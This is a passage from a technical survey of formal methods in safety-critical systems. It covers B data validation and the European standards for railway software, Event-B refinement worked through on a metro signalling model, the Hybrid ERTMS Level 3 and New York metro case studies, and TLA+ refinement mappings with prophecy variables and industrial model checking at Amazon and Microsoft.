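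Engineers also have to test the rules. Lecomte and colleagues have independent engineers read each rule and try it on data containing every kind of error it should catch. As a further safeguard, RATP's tool OVADO checks the data with two separate programs, one of which is ProB. These tools check the data against the rules, not the track itself, so they can miss a surveyor's mistake if the wrong number is plausible.

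In 2019, a French high-speed train went over a switch at La Milesse too fast, which Lecomte attributes to data errors that human checkers had missed. The French accident investigators afterwards called validation algorithms essential and named formal methods as one solution. Ter Beek and colleagues now describe data validation with B as standard practice in railway projects worldwide.

### What the European standards recommend

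EN 50128, the European standard for railway control software, appeared in 2001, with a second edition in 2011. Ter Beek and colleagues call formal methods mandatory for the most critical software in one passage and strongly recommended in another. The draft tables for the 2011 edition that Boulanger reproduces support the second description. For specifying requirements, they rate formal methods as "recommended" at safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. Structured methods and decision tables have the same top rating, and a supplier has to choose only one technique from the list, so it can build SIL 4 software without B.

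EN 50716, published in 2023, supersedes EN 50128 and also covers the software on trains. It keeps the earlier standard's recommendations on formal methods and puts more emphasis on formal and semi-formal modelling. EN 50128 remains in use until all of Europe has adopted the new standard.

The standards also classify tools by the harm their errors can do. A T2 tool helps to check software and might miss an error, while a T3 tool, such as a code generator, might introduce one. Atelier B was certified against EN 50128 in 2024. Lecomte wrote that year that the intended class was T2 and that code generation was excluded. A project therefore still needs separate evidence that its translator works correctly.

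### Who uses B, and why mostly in metros

Alstom is the most prominent user of B. Ter Beek and colleagues report that its Urbalis 400 train control system, developed with B, runs on more than 100 lines. Leuschel estimates that about 30% of the world's radio-based metro control systems use B. Siemens has used B for metro control since Météor. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues (2011), lists Paris line 1, São Paulo line 4 and Barcelona line 9 among Siemens's projects. Lecomte lists Paris lines 15 to 18 as planned uses of Atelier B.

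CLEARSY also sells a safety computer programmed in B. Lecomte (2025), in *Software Development (and other things) with B*, reports its use in railways and autonomous mobility projects. CLEARSY employees wrote or co-wrote most of these surveys, so their optimism should be discounted somewhat, but the installed systems leave little doubt that metros routinely use B.

Industrial use of B for software has declined outside railways, according to ter Beek and colleagues, who blame the need for experts and the cost of proof. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, industry adopts formal methods only when a standard or customer requires them, or when they make some task about ten times faster. Smartcard makers adopted B-related methods to obtain security certificates. They lost part of that incentive when a revision of the certification standard limited the requirement to higher levels.

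The metro market suited B. RATP was a customer large enough to help pay for B's tools, and it had the technical staff to insist on the method. Alstom and Siemens dominated the market, and both adapt existing models for new lines, which spreads the cost of proof over many contracts. The requirements also change slowly, as Météor's long life at version 1.0 suggests. In a product that changes every month, engineers would have to keep repairing proofs.

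Control software also suits B technically because it runs in a fixed cycle without parallel threads and relies mostly on Boolean values, whole numbers and tables. Badeau and Amelot recommend their process for logical software without floating-point arithmetic. This restriction excludes much engineering software. Lecomte adds that, for SIL 4 functions, a supplier using B does not have to pay two independent teams to develop the same software.

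Training seems to be less of an obstacle than formal methods are reputed to make it. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical team as one expert, often with a doctorate, and ordinary software engineers who can handle abstraction. Introductory courses and close support during the first months were enough training. A company with one small project may still struggle to justify hiring the expert.

Proof effort and repeated redesign are harder to avoid. In a project with the chip maker STMicroelectronics, CLEARSY used the related method Event-B to derive circuit designs from specifications. The circuits passed their tests, but one model took 190 iterations and five major reorganisations, the work occupied CLEARSY's best people, and the technology attracted no customers.

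The spread of data validation supports this explanation. Data validation uses the same mathematical language as B development and also needs engineers who can write formal rules. But it requires no refinement proofs, and a company can add it without changing how it writes software. Signalling suppliers that never adopted B for their programs could therefore use it to check their data.

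## Modelling whole systems in Event-B

The software in the train controller that could not stop trains precisely at stations was correct, but its specification was wrong. A B machine describes what a program must do when something calls it, so the proof does not cover trains, drivers and sensors, and cannot catch mistakes about them. Abrial designed Event-B to model these as well. An Event-B model is closed, which means that it contains the software and everything the software interacts with, and that only the model's own events can change its variables. Engineers have tried Event-B on spacecraft and aircraft, but most of the evidence here again comes from railways.

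### Contexts, machines and events

An event has a guard, which is a condition on the variables, and an action, which changes them. It may occur whenever its guard is true, and it happens in a single step. If several events have true guards, any one of them may occur next.

An Event-B event can happen only when its guard is true, whereas a B operation can be called when its precondition is false, and then anything may happen. A refined operation may therefore work in more states than the original, but a refined event may occur only where the original could. For example, if the abstract model keeps trains out of occupied blocks, the detailed model must do so too.

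A refinement can also add variables and events, but a new event must leave the abstract variables unchanged.

Fixed facts go into a context and changing ones into a machine. As an example, take a circular metro line with eight blocks, one direction of travel and between one and seven trains:

```
CONTEXT Line
SETS TRAIN
CONSTANTS next
AXIOMS
  finite(TRAIN)
  card(TRAIN) ∈ 1..7
  next = {1↦2, 2↦3, ..., 7↦8, 8↦1}
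END

MACHINE M0  SEES Line
VARIABLES pos
INVARIANTS pos ∈ TRAIN ↣ 1..8
EVENTS
  INITIALISATION
    pos :∈ TRAIN ↣ 1..8
  move
    ANY t WHERE t ∈ TRAIN ∧
      next(pos(t)) ∉ ran(pos)
    THEN pos(t) := next(pos(t))
    END
END
```

The arrow ↣ means that pos gives every train a block and never gives two trains the same one. The symbol :∈ means "becomes any member of", and ran(pos) is the set of occupied blocks. If train A is in block 2 and train B is in block 3, B can move but A has to wait.

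### The proof obligations

Let v be the abstract variables and w the concrete ones. I is the abstract invariant, and J is the concrete invariant, which includes the gluing invariant. An abstract event has guard G and action A(v, v′), and its refinement has guard H and action C(w, w′). The axioms of the context are available in every proof.

| Obligation | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant preservation | I(v) ∧ G(v) ∧ A(v, v′) ⇒ I(v′) | The event leaves the invariant true |
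| Feasibility | I(v) ∧ G(v) ⇒ ∃ v′ • A(v, v′) | Whenever the event may occur, it has a possible result |
| Guard strengthening | I(v) ∧ J(v, w) ∧ H(w) ⇒ G(v) | The refined event occurs only where the abstract one could |
| Simulation | I(v) ∧ J(v, w) ∧ H(w) ∧ C(w, w′) ⇒ ∃ v′ • A(v, v′) ∧ J(v′, w′) | Some abstract step matches each concrete step |
| New event | I(v) ∧ J(v, w) ∧ H(w) ∧ C(w, w′) ⇒ J(v, w′) | The abstract state can stay as it is |
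| Variant | I(v) ∧ J(v, w) ∧ H(w) ∧ C(w, w′) ⇒ V(w) ∈ ℕ ∧ V(w′) < V(w) | A new event uses up a finite supply |
| Deadlock freedom | I(v) ∧ J(v, w) ∧ (G₁ ∨ ... ∨ Gₘ) ⇒ H₁ ∨ ... ∨ Hₙ | If the abstract model can do something, so can the concrete one |

Guard strengthening and simulation together are forward simulation with the applicability condition reversed. The developer usually supplies a witness, a formula for an abstract value that no longer appears in the concrete model, so that the tool can split the simulation proof. As *Proof Hints for Event-B* (2012) explains, the developer must also show that a value satisfying this formula exists.

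The variant rule applies to events that the developer marks as convergent. *A CSP Account of Event-B Refinement* (2011) gives a weaker rule for "anticipated" events, which must not increase the variant. This lets a developer postpone the full termination proof to a later refinement. Deadlock freedom is optional, since some systems are meant to stop. In the formula, which follows *GeneSyst* (2010), the concrete guards H₁ to Hₙ include those of new events.

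M0 satisfies the obligations that apply to it. It has at most seven trains, which can always start in different blocks, and a train moves only into a free block, so no two trains ever share one. The model also cannot deadlock, because the nearest train behind any free block on the loop can move.

### A train that spans two blocks

Real trains do not jump from one block to the next. In the first refinement, a train has a head and a tail, which may be in neighbouring blocks. The head enters a new block first, and the tail follows in a separate event:

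```
MACHINE M1  REFINES M0
VARIABLES head, tail
INVARIANTS
  head = pos
  ∀t • tail(t) = head(t) ∨
       next(tail(t)) = head(t)
EVENTS
  enter  REFINES move
    ANY t WHERE head(t) = tail(t) ∧
      next(head(t)) ∉ ran(head)
    THEN head(t) := next(head(t))
    END
  clear  (new)
    ANY t WHERE head(t) ≠ tail(t)
    THEN tail(t) := head(t)
    END
END
```

Here t stands for any train, and each train starts with its head and tail in the same block. Guard strengthening holds because head equals pos. The new event, clear, changes only tail, so the abstract state stays the same. Its variant is the number of trains that span two blocks, which falls by one each time clear occurs.

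Every obligation is provable, yet the trains can collide. Suppose A has its tail in block 3 and its head in block 4, and B is in block 2. Block 3 contains no head, so B may enter it. The invariant of M0 has survived refinement, but pos now records only heads, so it merely keeps two heads out of the same block. The developer has to restate the safety property for whole trains:

∀t, u • t ≠ u ⇒ {head(t), tail(t)} ∩ {head(u), tail(u)} = ∅.

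Invariant preservation now fails for enter. The prover is left with the goal next(head(t)) ≠ tail(u), which does not follow from the guard, and the collision in block 3 is a counterexample. The repair is to change the guard to

next(head(t)) ∉ ran(head) ∪ ran(tail).

The new block then contains no part of another train, and the train's old block was already safe. Guard strengthening still holds because the new guard implies the old one.

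### Adding the signals

The guard of enter describes what trains do without explaining how a driver could know that the next block is free. The second refinement adds a signal at the entrance to each block. The set green contains the blocks whose signals are green, and it starts empty:

```
MACHINE M2  REFINES M1
VARIABLES head, tail, green
INVARIANTS
  green ⊆ 1..8
  green ∩ (ran(head) ∪ ran(tail)) = ∅
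EVENTS
  enter  REFINES enter
    ANY t WHERE head(t) = tail(t) ∧
      next(head(t)) ∈ green
    THEN
      head(t) := next(head(t))
      green := green \ {next(head(t))}
    END
  clear  REFINES clear  (unchanged)
  set_green  (new)
    ANY b WHERE b ∈ 1..8 \ green ∧
      b ∉ ran(head) ∪ ran(tail)
    THEN green := green ∪ {b}
    END
END
```

Both assignments in enter use the old value of head and take effect together. Guard strengthening for enter depends on the second invariant, that a green signal always protects an empty block, because nothing else connects a green signal with a free block. The variant for set_green is the number of signals that are not green.

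The model now separates two responsibilities. Drivers must not pass a red signal, and the controller must not show green for an occupied block.

### Choosing the order and dividing the model

New events cannot change old variables, and this largely determines the order of refinement. If a team realises only at M2 that trains can reverse, it cannot add reversing as a new event, because reversing changes the existing variable head. The team has to go back to M0 and revise every level. It is therefore best to introduce a variable together with everything that can change it, and to model the physical world before the controller.

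In *Formalising the Hybrid ERTMS Level 3 specification in iUML-B and Event-B*, Dghaym, Dalvandi and colleagues followed this order when modelling a European signalling standard. Their most abstract machine already lets a train split in two. Later refinements add track sections, detectors, permission to move and finally the controller. The team describes several false starts. In one, they added timers before the block state changes that the timers were supposed to trigger. They found this step useless and moved an abstract version of the block states to an earlier refinement.

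They also started with a model in which trains could collide and added safety later, whereas M0 is safe from the beginning. Both approaches work because refinement removes behaviour. Starting with a safe model is simpler when the safety property is clear, but theirs wasn't, because the standard lets some trains enter occupied sections at low speed and relies on the driver to avoid a collision.

A large model eventually needs dividing so that teams can refine the parts separately. M2 isn't ready for this, because set_green reads the true positions of the trains, which no controller can do. A further refinement would add the controller's record occ, which detectors update, with the invariant

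ran(head) ∪ ran(tail) ⊆ occ.

Then set_green can test b ∉ occ instead. This invariant ensures that a block recorded as free is really empty, which the Z schemas for the track could not express. The model can now be split into a train part that keeps head and tail and a controller part that keeps green and occ, with enter as an event they perform together. Another style of decomposition lets the parts share variables, and each part includes events that model what the other may do to those variables. Neither team may then change the representation of a shared variable alone.

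### Rodin and ProB

Most academic users write Event-B in Rodin, an open development environment that generates the proof obligations and passes them to provers. CLEARSY uses Atelier B, which also supports Event-B. Rodin names each obligation after its event, condition and kind. In an example from *Code Generation for Event-B* (2016), search/grd2/GRD is the obligation to prove that a refined search event implies the second guard of the abstract one. Rodin also checks that expressions are meaningful, so the developer must show that a set is not empty before taking its maximum.

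When a proof fails, ProB can help show whether the obligation is false. The developer fixes the number of trains and blocks, and ProB searches the reachable states. With two trains, it can find the two events that lead from the start to the collision in M1. A enters block 4, and B follows into block 3 before A's tail has left. ProB can also search for deadlocks and let a railway engineer step through a scenario.

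The choice of provers greatly affects how many proof obligations are discharged automatically. Dghaym and colleagues' model had 621. Rodin's default settings, with Atelier B's provers installed, discharged 47% of them automatically, while a tuned combination with other solvers discharged 593, or 95%. On slower machines, the same combination discharged about 88%. People proved the other 28, which were mostly facts about the first and last section that a train occupies.

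### Traps

Refinement strengthens guards and adds events. *Security Policy Enforcement Through Refinement Process* (2010) therefore also calls for checks that some event is always possible and that new events cannot run for ever, neither of which the safety obligations cover.

Strengthening a guard is the easiest way to fix a failed proof, but it is easy to make the guard too strong. Suppose an engineer lets a signal turn green only if the block and the one after it are both free. Every safety obligation for M2 remains provable, but if four trains start in blocks 1, 3, 5 and 7, no signal ever turns green and no train ever moves. *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a sorting model written by a language model. Extra guards let the program move the smallest remaining element into place only if it was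 already there.

The causes of deadlocks are hard to find because deadlock freedom is a single statement about all the guards together. When its proof fails, any of the guards may be wrong. Invariant preservation is proved separately for each event and invariant, so a failed proof shows which event and invariant are involved.

New events that run for ever are a different problem. Suppose the controller gains an event, cancel, that turns a green signal red. The controller can then set and cancel the same signal endlessly while the trains wait. The variant proof fails for cancel because the event increases the number of signals that are not green. If the railway allows at most a fixed number of cancellations between train movements, and k of them remain, the variant 2k + 8 − card(green) works for both events. Cancelling lowers 2k by two and raises 8 − card(green) by one, so the variant still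 decreases. If dispatchers may cancel as often as they like, the developer should leave the event without a termination proof rather than invent a limit.

No proof obligation can detect a false assumption about the environment. In M1, the event `clear` moves the tail up to the head, which assumes that trains stay in one piece. If wagons come loose in block 3, the model treats that block as free, the signal turns green, and every proof still holds.

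### Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3

Loose wagons are a central concern of Hybrid Level 3, a design for the European train control system. Trackside detectors are expensive, so the design divides each detector's section into virtual sub-sections, like Météor's virtual blocks. Trains report their positions by radio. *The Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Case Study*, by Hoang, Butler and Reichl, set the management of these sub-sections as a modelling problem for a 2018 conference. A train that can confirm it is complete occupies only the sub-sections where it stands. One that reports its position but cannot confirm this also blocks everything behind it in the detector's section, and a train without the European equipment blocks the whole section.

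Each sub-section is free, occupied, ambiguous (a train is there, and something else may be) or unknown. The specification lists 12 kinds of transition between these states, with variants, timers and priorities. Seven conference papers tackled the problem. In *An Event-B Model of the Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Standard*, Mammar, Frappier and colleagues used four refinements to prove the absence of collisions. They also found the state machine ambiguous because more than one transition could apply.

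Dghaym and colleagues found a more serious problem in an early version of their model. The controller could withdraw a train's permission to enter a stretch of track after the train had already entered it. The next version of the specification dropped such withdrawals, partly in response to their work, but still did not explain how a permission might change.

Their final model, with ten refinements, passed three of the specification's nine test scenarios, partly passed five and failed one. In the failed scenario, position reports arrive at intervals, so a train seems to jump over a sub-section. If the train cannot confirm that it is complete, the model combines the old position with the new report. A train last seen in sub-section 2 and now reported in 4 then occupies 2 and 4 but not 3, which violates the abstract event's requirement that positions have no gaps. Guard strengthening had already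 failed at this point, and running the scenario showed why. They planned to fix the model by keeping the report separate from the controller's estimate and updating the front and rear in two steps.

Thales, a signalling supplier, and the University of Düsseldorf took a different approach for a field demonstration. Between July and October 2017 they modelled the complete specification in classical B, because they needed text strings, loops and track data from files. ProB executed the model directly, without translating it into code, and was connected to a standard Thales control centre. In November and December the model helped to control real trains on a British test track. In one six-minute run it handled nearly every event within 0.14 seconds.

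The team reported more than 30 problems in the specification. One rule used "or" where it needed "and". A detector usually registers a train before the train's next report arrives, so the rule would have treated ordinary trains as unidentified. In another scenario, a train lost its radio link and kept moving, and the controller still listed the sub-section it occupied as free. The controller could then have offered that sub-section to another train.

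The team proved nothing and said they did not understand the design well enough to plan a safety proof. Running scenarios was therefore at least as productive as proof for finding faults in a new specification, but it could not establish that the corrected design is safe on every line.

### Proving a metro's signalling safe

CLEARSY has used Event-B for that purpose on metros. Its largest early project was New York's Flushing line, where Thales was installing communications-based train control. Trains on such a line report their positions by radio, and trackside computers tell each one how far it may go. *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) states the main property in terms of protection zones. It must always be possible to assign each train a zone that contains it, that it can stay inside by braking, and that holds no unlocked switch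 or other obstacle. No two zones may overlap. The team then proved that every event preserves this property.

One part of the reasoning concerns a signal in front of a switch. A dispatcher turns the signal red in order to move the switch, while a train may be approaching. The interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting signals and switch movements, keeps the switch locked for a time T if a train is already close. Suppose a driver who sees the red signal stops within time Tₛ and distance Dₛ. If T is longer than Tₛ, and both the approach zone and the zone where drivers can see the signal are longer than Dₛ, there are two cases:

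- **The train has not yet entered both zones.** It stops before the signal.
- **The train is inside both zones.** It stops before T runs out. If it has passed the signal by then, the detectors keep the switch locked.

The proof is short, but two of its assumptions were slightly false. Drivers lose sight of a signal just before they reach it, and detectors register a train only just after it has passed the signal. If a train is standing between these two points, its driver can't see the signal turn red, and the interlocking has no indication that the train is past the signal. The switch may therefore unlock in front of the train. The remedy is to place the detector's boundary very close to the signal.

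The formal proof revealed other cases that had not come up in discussion. In one, a train rolled slightly backwards while its motors were still cutting out, which could make the braking calculation wrong. The line's real slopes probably ruled this out, but nobody had checked.

The work lasted from November 2010 to December 2012 and took several person-years. About half of the effort went into finding the argument in ordinary language with the designers, a third into Event-B models and proofs, and a sixth into checking and writing up. The main product was a set of plain-English documents that listed every assumption and explained what could go wrong if it were false. The proof covered algorithms such as speed measurement but not the program code. A second project, for New York's general interface specification, needed less than half the work because it reused the models. CLEARSY's *New York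 City Metro* (2020) reports a further contract, for the Culver test track, from the assessor responsible for both lines' safety.

Octys, RATP's system for upgrading existing lines in Paris, posed a harder problem because it works alongside old interlockings whose internal design the proof team did not want to depend on. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Comptier, Déharbe and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team assumed that the interlocking was safe on its own and proved that each function of the new system kept it safe. The team grew from three engineers to five, not all full-time. In case the models had left out a function, they also checked every section of the source documents for anything that contradicted the proof.

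CLEARSY sells such proofs, and it has published too few examples of faults to show how much effort each one took to find. The way the effort was divided is more informative. Comptier and colleagues needed little effort to discharge the proof obligations because each model contained only an argument that the team had already worked out. Most of the difficulty lay in finding assumptions that were both sufficient and true.

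## Refinement mappings in TLA+

Event-B and TLA+ both describe a system by the steps it may take. An Event-B refinement is a list of proof obligations about individual events. Around 1990, however, Lamport found a way to write a whole system as one formula, so that a design implements a specification if the design's formula logically implies the specification's. Engineers use TLA+ mostly for distributed systems, in which several computers must agree on shared data even when networks lose messages and machines fail.

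### One formula for a system

A TLA+ formula is true or false of a behaviour, which is an infinite sequence of states. A system's formula normally has the form

Init ∧ □[Next]ᵥ ∧ L.

Init describes the starting states, and Next describes the possible steps, with primes for the values after a step, as in Z. The symbol □ means "always", and [Next]ᵥ means that a step either satisfies Next or leaves the variables v unchanged. Together, Init and □[Next]ᵥ form a safety property, which limits what the system may do. L is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually, and is usually a fairness condition. Weak fairness of an action A, written WFᵥ(A), means that if A stays possible forever from some point on, it eventually happens.

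Here are an hour clock and a clock that also shows minutes, both without fairness:

```
Hour ≜
  hr = 12
  ∧ □[hr′ = IF hr = 12 THEN 1 ELSE hr + 1]_hr

HourMin ≜
  hr = 12 ∧ min = 0
  ∧ □[ min′ = (min + 1) mod 60
       ∧ hr′ = IF min < 59 THEN hr
               ELSE IF hr = 12 THEN 1 ELSE hr + 1
     ]_⟨hr, min⟩
```

Between two changes of the hour, the clock specified by HourMin takes 59 steps that change only the minutes. For the hour clock these are stuttering steps, because hr stays the same. If Hour required hr to change at every step, no clock with a minute display could implement it. Because Hour allows stuttering, HourMin ⇒ Hour is true of every behaviour. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) gives a more general reason for allowing stuttering. A state assigns values to all variables, including those of unrelated systems, so a formula for one clock must not stop other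 clocks from changing while its own display stays the same.

A system that halts is one that stutters for ever, so both clocks are allowed to stop. Adding weak fairness of the tick forces a clock to run for ever. HourMin without fairness does not implement an hour clock with weak fairness, because HourMin may stop at 12:30.

### The proof conditions

The two clocks share the variable hr, but a design and its specification often represent the same information differently. A refinement mapping gives each of the specification's variables an expression in the design's variables. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) sets out what a developer must then prove. Below, 1 marks the design and 2 marks the specification. A star marks a formula from the specification in which these expressions have replaced the specification's variables, and Inv is an invariant of the design.

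| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Invariant, at the start | Init₁ ⇒ Inv |
| Invariant, at each step | Inv ∧ Next₁ ⇒ Inv′ |
| Refinement, at the start | Init₁ ⇒ Init₂* |
| Refinement, at each step | Inv ∧ Inv′ ∧ Next₁ ⇒ Next₂* ∨ (v₂*)′ = v₂* |
| Liveness | Init₁ ∧ □[Next₁]ᵥ ∧ L₁ ⇒ L₂* |

The refinement conditions amount to forward simulation with a function in place of a relation. Each step of the design must carry out an abstract step or leave the abstract variables unchanged. The invariant is needed because the step condition may fail in states the design can never reach.

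The conditions other than liveness concern single states or pairs of states, so the developer can check them without reasoning about infinite sequences. However, a design that starts correctly and then does nothing satisfies all these safety conditions, and only the liveness condition can rule it out.

### A counter with a lock

Suppose that each process in a finite set P adds 1 to a shared counter x and then stops. In the specification, an increment is a single step, and done is the set of processes that have finished:

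```
Init   ≜ x = 0 ∧ done = {}
Inc(p) ≜ p ∉ done ∧ x′ = x + 1 ∧ done′ = done ∪ {p}
Next   ≜ ∃ p ∈ P : Inc(p)
Spec   ≜ Init ∧ □[Next]_⟨x, done⟩ ∧ WF_⟨x, done⟩(Next)
```

In the program, a process copies x into its own variable t, adds 1 and writes the result back. It holds a lock while it does so:

| Program step | Effect | Abstract step |
|---|---|---|
| acquire | take the lock if it is free | stutter |
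| read | t := x | stutter |
| add | t := t + 1 | stutter |
| write | x := t | Inc(p) |
| release | free the lock | stutter |

The refinement mapping leaves x as it is and replaces done with the set of processes that have written to x, whether or not they have released the lock. If the developer counted a process as done only after the release, the write would change x but not done, and the step condition would fail.

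The write carries out Inc(p) only if t = x + 1 just beforehand. The invariant must therefore require that a process about to add has t = x, a process about to write has t = x + 1, and a process holds the lock exactly when it is between acquiring and releasing it. A write by one process cannot make another's t out of date, because no other process is between acquiring and releasing the lock at that time. The remaining steps change neither x nor the set of processes that have written.

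To prove liveness, suppose that some process has not yet written. If the lock is free, that process can take it; otherwise, the process holding the lock can continue. Some step is therefore possible, and weak fairness of the program's steps ensures that one happens. At most four other steps can come between two writes, so writes continue until every process has finished. Fairness is an assumption about the computer, and it is false if a process can crash while holding the lock, in which case the others may wait for ever.

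If the processes kept incrementing, weak fairness would no longer guarantee each one a turn, since others might take the lock whenever it became free. Strong fairness would guarantee this, because it requires an action to happen if it becomes possible again and again.

### The same counter without a lock

Without the lock, processes A and B can interleave like this:

| Step | x | A's t | B's t | done |
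|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | – | {} |
| A reads | 0 | 0 | – | {} |
| B reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | {} |
| A adds | 0 | 1 | 0 | {} |
| B adds | 0 | 1 | 1 | {} |
| A writes | 1 | 1 | 1 | {A} |
| B writes | 1 | 1 | 1 | {A, B} |

B's write changes done but not x, so it is neither an increment nor a stuttering step, and the refinement fails. The proof fails one step earlier, at A's write. B is then about to write 1, but the invariant requires x + 1, which is now 2. Lamport analyses a similar program and points out that N processes can leave x at any value from 1 to N.

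If the specification contained only x, B's write would count as stuttering, and with two processes every safety condition would hold. The lost increment would violate only a liveness condition that x must eventually reach 2. With three processes, x can fall from 2 to 1 if C reads 0, A and B then increment x one after the other, and C writes 1.

### History and stuttering variables

Some correct designs have no refinement mapping to their specification. This can happen when the specification has internal variables, which help describe the system but are hidden from its users. TLA+ hides such a variable with a temporal form of "there exists", so the specification allows a behaviour if some sequence of values for the variable fits it. A refinement mapping has to calculate each of those values from the design's current state, which may not contain enough information.

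*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988; journal version 1991) describes three reasons why a correct design may have no refinement mapping to its specification. The specification's state may include information that the design has discarded, a choice may occur earlier in the specification than in the design, or the specification may take more steps. The remedy is to add an auxiliary variable to the design's formula. The variable does not affect visible behaviour, and programmers do not have to implement it.

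A history variable records the past. The mean calculator described earlier keeps only a total and a count, but a history variable can collect the numbers as they arrive and so supply the list in the specification.

A stuttering variable adds steps to an implementation that takes fewer steps than its specification. If the minutes are hidden, the hour clock implements the hour-and-minute clock, since both show the same sequence of hours, but it takes one step where the specification takes 60. A variable s that counts down from 59 to 0 before each change of hour adds the missing steps, and the refinement mapping replaces min with 59 − s.

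### Prophecy variables and the lottery

A prophecy variable predicts a future choice. It can handle the lottery that defeated forward simulation, in which the specification draws a number at Open and the program draws it only at Reveal. Let state and out be visible, where out is the last number announced, and let the specification keep its secret number in a hidden variable, held. The verifier adds a variable p to the program, which starts as either 1 or 2:

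```
Open ≜
  state = "closed" ∧ state′ = "open" ∧ out′ = out
  ∧ p′ = p                       (added)

Reveal(i) ≜
  state = "open" ∧ state′ = "closed" ∧ out′ = i
  ∧ p = i ∧ p′ ∈ {1, 2}          (added)
```

Reveal can now announce only the number that p predicted, and it then makes a new prediction for the next round. The refinement mapping is

held ← IF state = "open" THEN p ELSE "none".

If p is 2, opening the program's lottery corresponds to drawing 2 in the specification, and the later announcement of 2 matches. The additions remove no visible behaviour, because for any sequence of announcements there are values of p that predict it correctly.

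Lamport and Merz give a general recipe for a prophecy variable that makes a single prediction. The verifier lets the variable start with any possible prediction, allows each predicted action only if the prediction matches, and leaves the variable unchanged in all other actions. If a prediction cannot be fulfilled, the system stutters for ever. Its safety formula already allows this, and any fairness condition that forbids stopping excludes such behaviours.

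Prophecy variables are also useful for real algorithms. In one example, several writers each have their own memory register, and a reader wants the values of all the registers at a single moment. It reads them repeatedly until two successive passes agree. In the specification, the whole read is one hidden step. Suppose a writer changes its register just after the reader's second pass has read it. If no other register changes, the reader returns the old value, so the hidden step must come before the write. If another writer then changes a register that the pass has not reached, the reader has to try again and returns the new value, so the hidden step must come after the first write. The first write happens before it is determined which case applies, so a prophecy variable predicts which set of values the reader will return.

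### When a mapping is certain to exist

Verifiers had used history variables since the 1970s. Jim Saxe then found a simple example that they could not handle, according to the note on Microsoft's page for *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*. Abadi and Lamport proved that history and prophecy variables together are enough. If a design implements a specification, adding such variables to the design makes a refinement mapping possible, under three conditions:

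- **The design is machine closed.** Its liveness condition forbids no finite run that Init and Next allow, so the design cannot reach a point from which it is impossible to satisfy that condition.
- **The specification has finite invisible nondeterminism.** Any finite stretch of visible behaviour fits only finitely many internal choices.
- **The specification is internally continuous.** If it forbids a complete behaviour, one can tell this from the visible part, which may be infinite, and a finite portion of the whole.

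A specification can easily violate the condition on nondeterminism. For example, it might start a hidden variable y at any whole number, lower y each time it adds 1 to x, and stop when y reaches zero. A design that adds 1 to x a finite number of times and then stops has the same visible behaviours, but the specification violates the condition because y has infinitely many possible starting values. Internal continuity fails if, for instance, a hidden variable must record from the start whether the system will ever halt.

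The original prophecy variables resembled history variables with time reversed, and Lamport and Merz admit that they never managed to define one for a realistic example. The new prophecy variables predict the next action and also make the three conditions unnecessary. History, prophecy and stuttering variables are always enough, provided the language can express the necessary definitions. In the whole-number example, Lamport and Merz predict an upper bound n for x and replace y with n − x.

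The general proof works by predicting the system's entire future, which Lamport and Merz say defeats the purpose of refinement mappings. So although the theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, it gives little help in finding a usable one.

### Model checking and proof

Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, show engineers how to state a refinement so that tools can check it. For the counter, with stage[p] as the next step of process p, the developer writes

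```
C ≜ INSTANCE Counter WITH
      done ← {p ∈ P : stage[p] ∈ {"release", "end"}}

THEOREM Spec ⇒ C!Spec
```

C!Spec is the abstract specification after the substitution. The model checker TLC can test the theorem by exploring every reachable state of a small instance. The locked counter has 21 reachable states with two processes, 76 with three and about 49 million with ten. As with the railway track, a small instance can miss faults. For example, without the lock, x can decrease only if there are three or more processes.

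The TLA+ Proof System, TLAPS, checks proofs that can cover any number of processes. *TLA Proofs* (2016) demonstrates it on Peterson's algorithm, which prevents two processes from being in a critical section at the same time, starting from a version written as ordinary-looking pseudocode. The drawback is the work of writing the proof, because, as Lamport notes, the writer has to break it into steps that a prover can handle, and these may be "infuriatingly simple".

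### Finding errors in designs at Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. In 2015, Chris Newcombe and colleagues reported that seven teams had used it and that engineers new to the language got useful results within two to three weeks. In the database DynamoDB, TLC found a fault that could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the fault, which took at least 35 steps to reach. These specifications described the designs, so checking them did not show that the code followed the designs.

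Microsoft tried to close this gap for its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a platform of about 63,000 lines of C++ that stores tamper-proof records. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues describe the work in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024). CCF copies each transaction to several computers, called nodes, one of which acts as leader. A transaction is committed once a majority of the nodes have it. The developers based CCF's protocol on a published one called Raft, but changed so much that Raft's correctness proof no longer applied.

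After 48 hours on a 128-core machine, TLC found the first serious bug, which affected elections during a change of membership. If the old members are nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the new ones are 3, 4 and 5, a candidate should need a majority of each group, but CCF counted votes across all five. Node 4 could win with votes from 3, 4 and 5 while node 1, which had not yet received the change, won with votes from 1 and 2, leaving the system with two leaders at once.

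Exhaustive checking was too slow for regular use unless the model was tightly limited. The team also used simulation, in which TLC explores random behaviours for a fixed time. They made failures less likely in simulation so that more runs made progress.

The team used trace validation to compare the code with the specification. They added 15 logging statements to the test version and wrote a specification that allows an action only if it matches the next line of the log. TLC then searches for a behaviour of the design that fits the whole log. If the log omits an event, such as a lost message, TLC can insert it. If the log records an event that the design doesn't model, the design stutters. Because one match is enough, depth-first search reduced the time to check one log from about an hour to less than a second.

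The logging took about a day. The rest of the work took about two engineer-months, mostly spent on improving TLC, working out whether each mismatch was a mistake in the code or the specification, and reconciling the different levels of detail in the two. Extending the method to a simpler specification, which describes what CCF guarantees to its users, took about one engineer-week.

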